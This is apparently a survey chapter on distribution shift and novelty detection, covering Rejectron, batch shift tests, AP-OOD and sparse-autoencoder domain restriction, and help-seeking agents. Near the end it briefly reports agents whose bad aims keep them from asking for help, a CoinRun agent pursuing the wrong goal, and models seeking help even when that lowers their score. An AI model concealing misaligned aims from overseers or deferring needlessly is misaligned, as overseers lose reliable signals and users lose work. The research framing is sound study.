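The hospital may not care whether a film is unfamiliar if the diagnosis is right. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, aim directly at this. Their algorithm receives n labelled training inputs and n unlabelled deployment inputs, and returns a two-class classifier h along with a region of inputs on which h will answer. It rejects everything outside that region. They prove that, with high probability,

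share of the training distribution rejected + share of deployment inputs accepted and misclassified ≤ ε

The deployment inputs can be anything, even chosen by an adversary, but the labelling rule must stay fixed and belong to a known family with finite VC dimension d. Ignoring logarithmic factors, ε is about √(d/n), and no algorithm can do much better. Halving ε therefore takes four times as much data, compared with twice as much when the training and deployment distributions are the same.

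The algorithm, called Rejectron, works as follows:

1. Train h on the labelled training inputs.
2. Search the family for another classifier that agrees with h on the training inputs but disagrees with it on many accepted deployment inputs.
3. Reject all inputs on which the two disagree, and repeat until the search finds nothing.

The proof assumes that the family contains the correct rule, which agrees with h on the training inputs. If h were wrong about many accepted deployment inputs, the correct rule would disagree with h on those inputs, so it would meet the search's criteria and the search would continue.

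For example, suppose the correct rule labels inputs positive inside some interval and negative outside it. The training inputs between 4 and 6 are all positive, and those below 2 or above 8 are all negative. The interval could start anywhere between 2 and 4 and end anywhere between 6 and 8, so the algorithm rejects a large group of deployment inputs at 7. An input at 50 must be negative, even if it is far from every training example, because an interval containing both 5 and 50 would also contain the negative examples just above 8. The algorithm can therefore accept it without deciding whether it is novel.

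Tuberculosis fits this framework if the question is whether a film is abnormal, because that question has a right answer. Goldwasser and colleagues make the same point using COVID-19 and a system trained on older lung scans. If the only labels are clear, pneumonia and effusion, no classifier can label tuberculosis correctly, so the assumption that a correct classifier exists fails. Goldwasser and colleagues also show that if the best classifier has an error rate of η on both distributions, no method can guarantee a total of errors and rejections below the order of √η, which is 10% when η is 1%.

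No useful limit on the share of deployment inputs rejected can hold in every case, because sometimes the classifier should reject them all. The share is at most the rejection rate on training inputs plus the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the training and deployment distributions give to the same set of inputs. If dark films rise from 10% to 40% of all films and nothing else changes, this distance is 30 percentage points. With a 2% rejection rate on training films, the classifier might reject up to 32% of the new hospital's films. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that uneven rejections can harm some groups of people.

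In a small experiment, a classifier was trained on lower-case letters and tested on a mixture of lower-case and capital letters. A variant of Rejectron that does not use labels rejected mostly capitals and was accurate on the letters it accepted.

Computation is the main obstacle. Each search requires a procedure that finds the classifier with the fewest errors on any labelled set, and ordinary network training isn't guaranteed to find it. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, point out that the known alternative probably takes more than polynomial time even for rules as simple as "fever and cough but no rash".

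### Accept or refuse a whole batch

Klivans and colleagues make the problem easier by allowing the algorithm to refuse the entire batch. It receives labelled training data and unlabelled deployment data, and must satisfy two conditions:

- *Soundness*: if it accepts, then with high probability its classifier has an error rate of at most ε on the deployment distribution.
- *Completeness*: if the deployment inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs, it accepts with high probability.

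Soundness holds for any deployment distribution, but the proofs assume a known kind of training distribution, such as a Gaussian. One algorithm compares the *moments* of the training and deployment distributions, which are averages of products of up to k features. If any moment differs noticeably, the algorithm returns no classifier. Otherwise it fits a polynomial of degree k to the training labels and classifies by its sign. This works because the squared difference between two polynomials is also a polynomial, so if the moments match, two polynomials that nearly agree on the training data must also nearly agree in deployment.

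Data with 100 features have about 4.6 million moments up to degree 4. For a single flat boundary and Gaussian training data, Klivans and colleagues found a faster method that takes time d^O(log 1/ε), where d is now the number of features. It checks that the remaining plausible boundaries give conflicting labels to few deployment inputs. If the boundary passes through the centre of the data, the time is polynomial in d and 1/ε.

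Some families are much harder to learn with this guarantee. Learning a convex region ordinarily takes time of roughly 2^√d, where d is the number of features, but with the guarantee it takes at least 2^Ω(d). For 100 features, ignoring constants, that is about 1,000 steps compared with about 10³⁰.

*Learning Intersections of Halfspaces with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2024) later gave a faster algorithm for learning regions with several flat boundaries through the centre. It also proved that a common type of algorithm, which uses only averages over the data, cannot run in polynomial time for two boundaries in general position. These results are far from covering the deep networks used to read X-rays.

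Completeness guarantees acceptance only when the distribution of deployment inputs is unchanged, so the algorithm may refuse every batch from a harmless new scanner. If no classifier is always right, the error is only guaranteed to be at most a multiple of λ* plus ε, where λ* is the unmeasurable term from the domain adaptation bound. Klivans and colleagues prove that some dependence on λ* is unavoidable, so a new class without a label still weakens the guarantee.

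### What a batch test can detect

A large batch can reveal a change that is hard to see in single films. The earlier detector, with a 5% false-alarm rate, flagged 590 of 10,000 films when 100 of them showed tuberculosis. Without tuberculosis, it would flag about 500, with a standard deviation of 22. The 90 extra flags are therefore strong evidence that something has changed. In a batch of 1,000 films with the same share of tuberculosis, it would flag 59 instead of 50, which could easily be chance.

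This calculation assumes that the false-alarm rate is exactly 5%. If the threshold comes from 999 held-out films, the real rate has a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points, or 69 flags in 10,000, so 90 extra flags are no longer surprising. Bates and colleagues found the same problem with Fisher's method, a standard way of combining p-values, and provide a correction. Without the correction, a test designed for a 5% false-alarm rate gives false alarms 20.5% of the time when the batch is three times as large as the held-out set.

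*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2019) compared batch tests on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs with simulated changes such as noise, rotation and missing classes. The best method tested whether the distribution of each of the classifier's output probabilities differed between old and new images, using a stricter significance level to account for the number of comparisons. The table gives the share of changes it detected.

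| Size of the change | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0% | 14% | 40% | 54% |
| Medium | 14% | 38% | 66% | 76% |
| Large | 32% | 82% | 96% | 100% |

When a change affected only 10% of the images, the method detected it 25% of the time with 100 images and 66% with 10,000. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that detectors for single inputs may suit such cases better.

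A detected change may be harmless, since almost any difference becomes statistically significant with enough images. In one experiment, a classifier was trained on photographs of 100 objects taken from one side and then given photographs taken from the other. The batch test clearly detected the difference, but the classifier remained accurate. The test even found a difference between the standard training and test sets of MNIST digits, where the sixes slant slightly differently.

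Labels are needed to tell whether a change is harmful. Rabanser and colleagues train a second classifier to tell old images from new ones, then ask for labels for the images it most confidently identifies as new. If the original classifier does badly on these, the change is probably harmful. In their experiments, this method required labels for between 0.1% and 1% of the images, so a radiologist might need to read between 10 and 100 of the new hospital's 10,000 films.

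## Does training on very broad data remove the problem?

Most of the models described so far learned from a single archive or a labelled collection such as ImageNet. The training data of a model trained on much of the internet include night pictures, fog, sketches and scans from many makes of scanner, so fewer changes at deployment should produce inputs outside their support. Such a model has also been trained to distinguish far more kinds of things, so its features are more likely to capture what separates a new class from the known ones.

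Broad training data can help with harmless changes, as it did on the indoor scenes that Chaudhari and colleagues used to test CoLOR. With ResNet-50 features, a classifier trained only on the labelled scenes was 72% accurate on the shifted known classes, and adaptation with CoLOR raised this to 83%. With features from CLIP ViT-L/14, a larger model trained on captioned internet images, accuracy was 97% without adaptation, so better features helped more than adaptation did in this test.

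CLIP may have been trained on some of these photographs, or on very similar ones. Chaudhari and colleagues warn that because the training data of such models are not public, nobody can assemble classes or changes that are certain to be new to them. The 97% is therefore weak evidence of how CLIP would handle inputs unlike any in its training data, though this may not matter to a hospital that only wants accurate diagnoses.

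Broad training also makes it possible to adapt a model without changing its parameters, by putting a few worked examples in the prompt. This is called *in-context learning*. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) surveys tests in which it worked better than fine-tuning when labelled examples were scarce and worse when they were plentiful. In-context learning also does worse when the examples in the prompt differ from the new input in style or class frequencies, so the mismatch between old and new data can reappear inside the prompt.

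### Detection improves slowly with scale

Li and colleagues found that larger models detect new classes better. At a 5% false-alarm rate, maximum softmax probability missed 77% of ImageNet-OOD images with a ResNet-50. It missed 56% with ViT-G/14 DINOv2, the largest model they tested, which learned from a huge collection of unlabeled internet images. Using the largest logit as the score reduced that to 45%.

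To find the source of the remaining error, they ran their oracle test on 12 models of increasing size. Even with the largest DINOv2 model, the oracle's AUROC was more than 5 points below perfect, so it misranked more than one in 20 pairs of images. They again call this error irreducible for any detector that uses these features.

The gap between the oracle and the best of six real detectors was even larger, and much of it again came from irrelevant features. Broad training adds features that could reveal a new class, but it does not indicate which of them the detector should use.

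Across 54 models, detection generally improved with accuracy on ImageNet. It was much better for models pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a larger version of the collection, though their accuracy was about the same. These models did better because the images in ImageNet-OOD come from ImageNet-21K, so they had already trained on the things that were supposed to be new.

Whether broad pretraining counts as cheating depends on whether "new" means new to the classifier or new to medicine. Tuberculosis is new to a classifier with three labels, but X-rays from many countries would include many tuberculosis films, and a network pretrained on them would probably have features that separate tuberculosis from pneumonia. Such pretraining therefore seems to solve the problem for classes that are missing only from the hospital's own archive. It helps much less with a disease that nobody has X-rayed yet, such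 as COVID-19 in early 2019.

### What is a language model's training distribution?

A language model's training distribution is hard to identify. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) lists three obstacles: developers keep the data secret, the data are so broad that it is difficult to find anything outside them, and training has several stages.

A chatbot typically learns to predict web text, then to follow instructions, then to produce answers that people prefer. A request in an obscure dialect might be common in the first stage and absent from the others, so whether it falls within the training distribution depends on the stage. Models usually learn to refuse harmful requests in the later stages, so a model may fail to refuse a harmful request that is familiar only from web text.

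Researchers cannot easily confirm that a test input is new either. *WildTrace* (2026) found that methods for detecting whether a text was in the training data perform poorly after large-scale later-stage training. Some appeared to work when the texts from outside the training data came from a different domain, but they were detecting the difference in domain, not whether a text had been used in training. *From Unfamiliar to Familiar* (2026) reports better detection of pretraining text using the model's gradients, so whether such detection can be made reliable is still an open question. But even a perfect test would show only whether a particular text was in the data, and researchers need to know whether anything like it was.

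*At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) avoids this difficulty by training a small model from scratch on TinyStories, a set of simple stories written by GPT-4. The stories should contain essentially no typos, so misspelling a chosen share of an input's words controls how unfamiliar it is. This makes the test well controlled, but the model is much simpler than the ones people use.

The other option is to define "familiar" by a task instead of by everything the model has read. Confidence scores do badly under this definition too. Li and colleagues tested BART, a pretrained language model fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. It was 96% accurate on its own test data, but at a 5% false-alarm rate, its confidence scores failed to flag about 95% of sentence pairs from a collection based on image captions. Accepting those pairs may be right, because they have the same three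 possible labels. But the scores also failed to flag more than 80% of pairs from a question-answering task, where those labels don't apply.

### Pooling the tokens of a text

A language model computes a feature vector for each *token*, a word or piece of a word. Detectors usually average these vectors and measure the Mahalanobis distance of the average. Hofmann and colleagues show how averaging can fail. Suppose every familiar text has two tokens, with vectors (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and every unfamiliar text has two tokens, with vectors (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Both kinds of text average to (0, 0), so no detector that uses only the average can separate them.

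Their method, AP-OOD, learns which tokens to emphasise. For a learned vector w, it computes a weighted average of the tokens' projections:

a(text) = Σₛ πₛ (w · zₛ), where πₛ is proportional to exp(β w · zₛ)

Here zₛ is the vector of token s, and β controls how much extra weight the largest projections get. The novelty score is essentially the squared difference between a(text) and the same quantity computed over all the training texts, summed over many vectors w. When β = 0, every token counts equally, and with enough vectors w the method reduces to Mahalanobis distance.

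With w = (1, 1) and β = 1, the tokens of a familiar text in the example have projections of 2 and −2. The first token gets nearly all the weight, so a(text) is 1.93. The training texts as a whole give the same value, so the squared difference is zero. Both tokens of an unfamiliar text have a projection of 0, so a(text) is 0 and the squared difference is about 3.7.

Training chooses the vectors w to keep familiar texts' distances small. Setting every w to zero would minimize those distances but detect nothing, a kind of collapse that can also occur in Deep SVDD. To prevent this, the loss includes the term −log ‖w‖², which grows without limit as w approaches zero.

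Hofmann and colleagues tested two systems. One summarises BBC news articles from the XSUM collection, and its unfamiliar inputs were other news articles, Reddit posts and casual dialogues. The other translates English into French, and its unfamiliar inputs included legal, medical and religious texts. The table gives average results for detectors applied to the input text, with miss rates measured at a 5% false-alarm rate.

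| Detector | Summaries: AUROC | Summaries: misses | Translation: AUROC | Translation: misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.804 | 61% | 0.710 | 80% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.884 | 40% | 0.710 | 80% |
| Deep SVDD | 0.916 | 28% | 0.697 | 83% |
| AP-OOD | 0.989 | 5% | 0.748 | 75% |

The gain on summaries is large. Most of it comes from the hardest case, articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, where misses fell from 74% with Deep SVDD to 13% with AP-OOD. Flagging these articles is useful even though they are ordinary news, because earlier research found that a summariser trained on the BBC often outputs a line about image copyright when given a CNN article. On translation, AP-OOD still misses three quarters of the unfamiliar texts. The summarisation and translation models are also small and have known training sets, which avoids the obstacles that Hofmann and colleagues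 list for large models.

### Requests outside an intended domain

A company that deploys a general model for a specific use, such as a banking assistant, can define "familiar" with a sample of the requests it wants the assistant to handle. Other kinds of requests are then out of scope, even if they were common in the model's training data.

Shaheen and Mendelson (2026), in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, detect such requests from the way a model's internal features follow one another. They use *sparse autoencoders*, networks that rewrite a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, many of which have a recognisable meaning such as "business acquisitions". Their detector works as follows:

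1. It averages each feature over the tokens of a text and discards features that are active in almost any text.
2. It keeps the ten strongest features at each layer of the model.
3. From in-scope texts alone, it estimates p(j | i), how often feature j at one layer follows feature i at the layer before.
4. It scores a new text by the average of −log p(j | i) over all pairs of active features in adjacent layers.

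A transition with a probability of 0.09 adds 2.4 to the sum used to compute that average, and one with a probability of 0.001 adds 6.9, so unusual transitions raise the score.

They compared this with a likelihood ratio, which uses two language models: the original and a copy fine-tuned on in-scope texts. A text is suspicious if the original assigns it a higher probability than the copy does. This is perhaps the best argument for broad training, because a model of text in general is a reasonable substitute for the missing p(x | unfamiliar).

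The table gives AUROCs for two sizes of Gemma 2, an open model from Google with 2 or 9 billion parameters.

| In scope, out of scope | Transitions, 2B | Transitions, 9B | Likelihood ratio, 2B | Likelihood ratio, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts, film reviews | 0.92 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| One news topic, three others | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Five kinds of command, two others (SNIPS) | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
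| 150 kinds of request, others (CLINC150) | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.85 |

The likelihood ratio is almost perfect when the texts differ in style as well as subject, but much weaker at separating news topics. Fine-tuning on sports news probably makes all news more probable, including the topics the detector should reject. Transitions work better on news topics but fail on CLINC150 with the smaller model. Shaheen and Mendelson attribute this failure to the dataset's scope of 150 intents, which are too specific for the features to resolve. The larger model does better on CLINC150 but worse on news topics and commands, so increasing model size is not a reliable fix here.

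Some of the decisions counted as errors were reasonable. When business news was in scope, the technology stories that the detector accepted most confidently were mainly about earnings and markets, such as a report of higher profits at Intel.

### Acting cautiously in unfamiliar situations

Plaut argues in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* that if a situation is still unfamiliar after broad training, an AI agent should ask for help or take a safe fallback action, such as doing nothing. Training cannot cover everything, because the world keeps changing and some new situations are ambiguous whatever the model has learned. For example, a robot that learned to make coffee on clear worktops cannot know whether it is allowed to knock over a vase. People cannot watch every agent all the time, but one person might supervise many agents that ask for help only when they need it.

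Plaut accepts that an agent with bad aims would not ask for help, and presents the proposal as part of training an agent to be uncertain about its objective, not as a way to catch one that is already misaligned. The agenda also leaves out failures that were present in training, and harm that arises when agents that are each safe alone interact. Plaut concedes that requests for help may become unmanageable with enough agents, and that companies may deploy the agents anyway.

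The proposal has some theoretical support. If one action leads to high reward forever and another to none, an agent that learns only by trial and error may find out too late which is which. Plaut and colleagues prove that an agent with a mentor can do nearly as well as the mentor over a long run while asking for help less and less often. The proof assumes that lessons carry over between similar situations. It also assumes that the agent can measure similarity perfectly, which Plaut calls unrealistic and which novelty detectors fail to do.

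An experiment with the video game CoinRun shows the difficulty. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent collected it about 95% of the time. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the right-hand wall. They then tested various signals for deciding when an agent should hand over to an expert. Deep ensembles and versions of SVDD did no better than asking for help at random. Asking when the agent's most probable action had a low probability worked better, but only moderately well. So did asking with a fixed probability at every step, which helps because an agent that is still playing has probably missed the coin. This method would fail if reaching the wrong goal did immediate harm.

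Language models may provide better signals. Plaut and colleagues tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions and found that the probability a model gave its chosen answer predicted whether that answer was correct, and that this prediction was better in more capable models. In chat models, the probabilities were badly calibrated at every level of capability, so a threshold on them would need tuning.

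A 2025 experiment tested caution more directly. Bonagiri, Plaut and colleagues gave 12 language models 144 simulated tasks involving tools, and told them to quit if, for example, they could not rule out bad consequences. Another language model graded the results on a scale from 0 to 3. Safety rose by 0.40 on average and helpfulness fell by 0.03. Mentioning that quitting was possible, without saying when to quit, raised safety by only 0.17. Plaut notes that the experiment had no comparison with a prompt that urged safety without mentioning quitting, so the option to quit may not have caused the improvement.

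Work from 2026 looks more closely at when an agent should ask. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) sets out the rule that an agent should defer when

its own expected loss > the expert's expected loss + the cost of asking

This differs from asking for help whenever uncertainty is high. If a blurred film gives the classifier a 40% chance of error and the radiologist 38%, asking gains little, but it may well be worthwhile for a film where the chances are 20% and 5%. The warning also has to come early, since help is useless after the agent has deleted the files. But the rule relies on an estimate of the agent's expected loss, which can be badly wrong when the input belongs to a new class.

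The same survey describes a 2026 study by Edwards and Schuster in which coding agents use their uncertainty to decide whether to ask about incomplete instructions, and *ReDAct* (2026) also bases deferral on uncertainty. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) reports that models ask even when asking is certain to lower their score. These models can evidently be willing to ask, but hard questions and incomplete instructions are easier to notice than an unfamiliar situation that looks ordinary, like the one in which the CoinRun agent reached the wall without difficulty.
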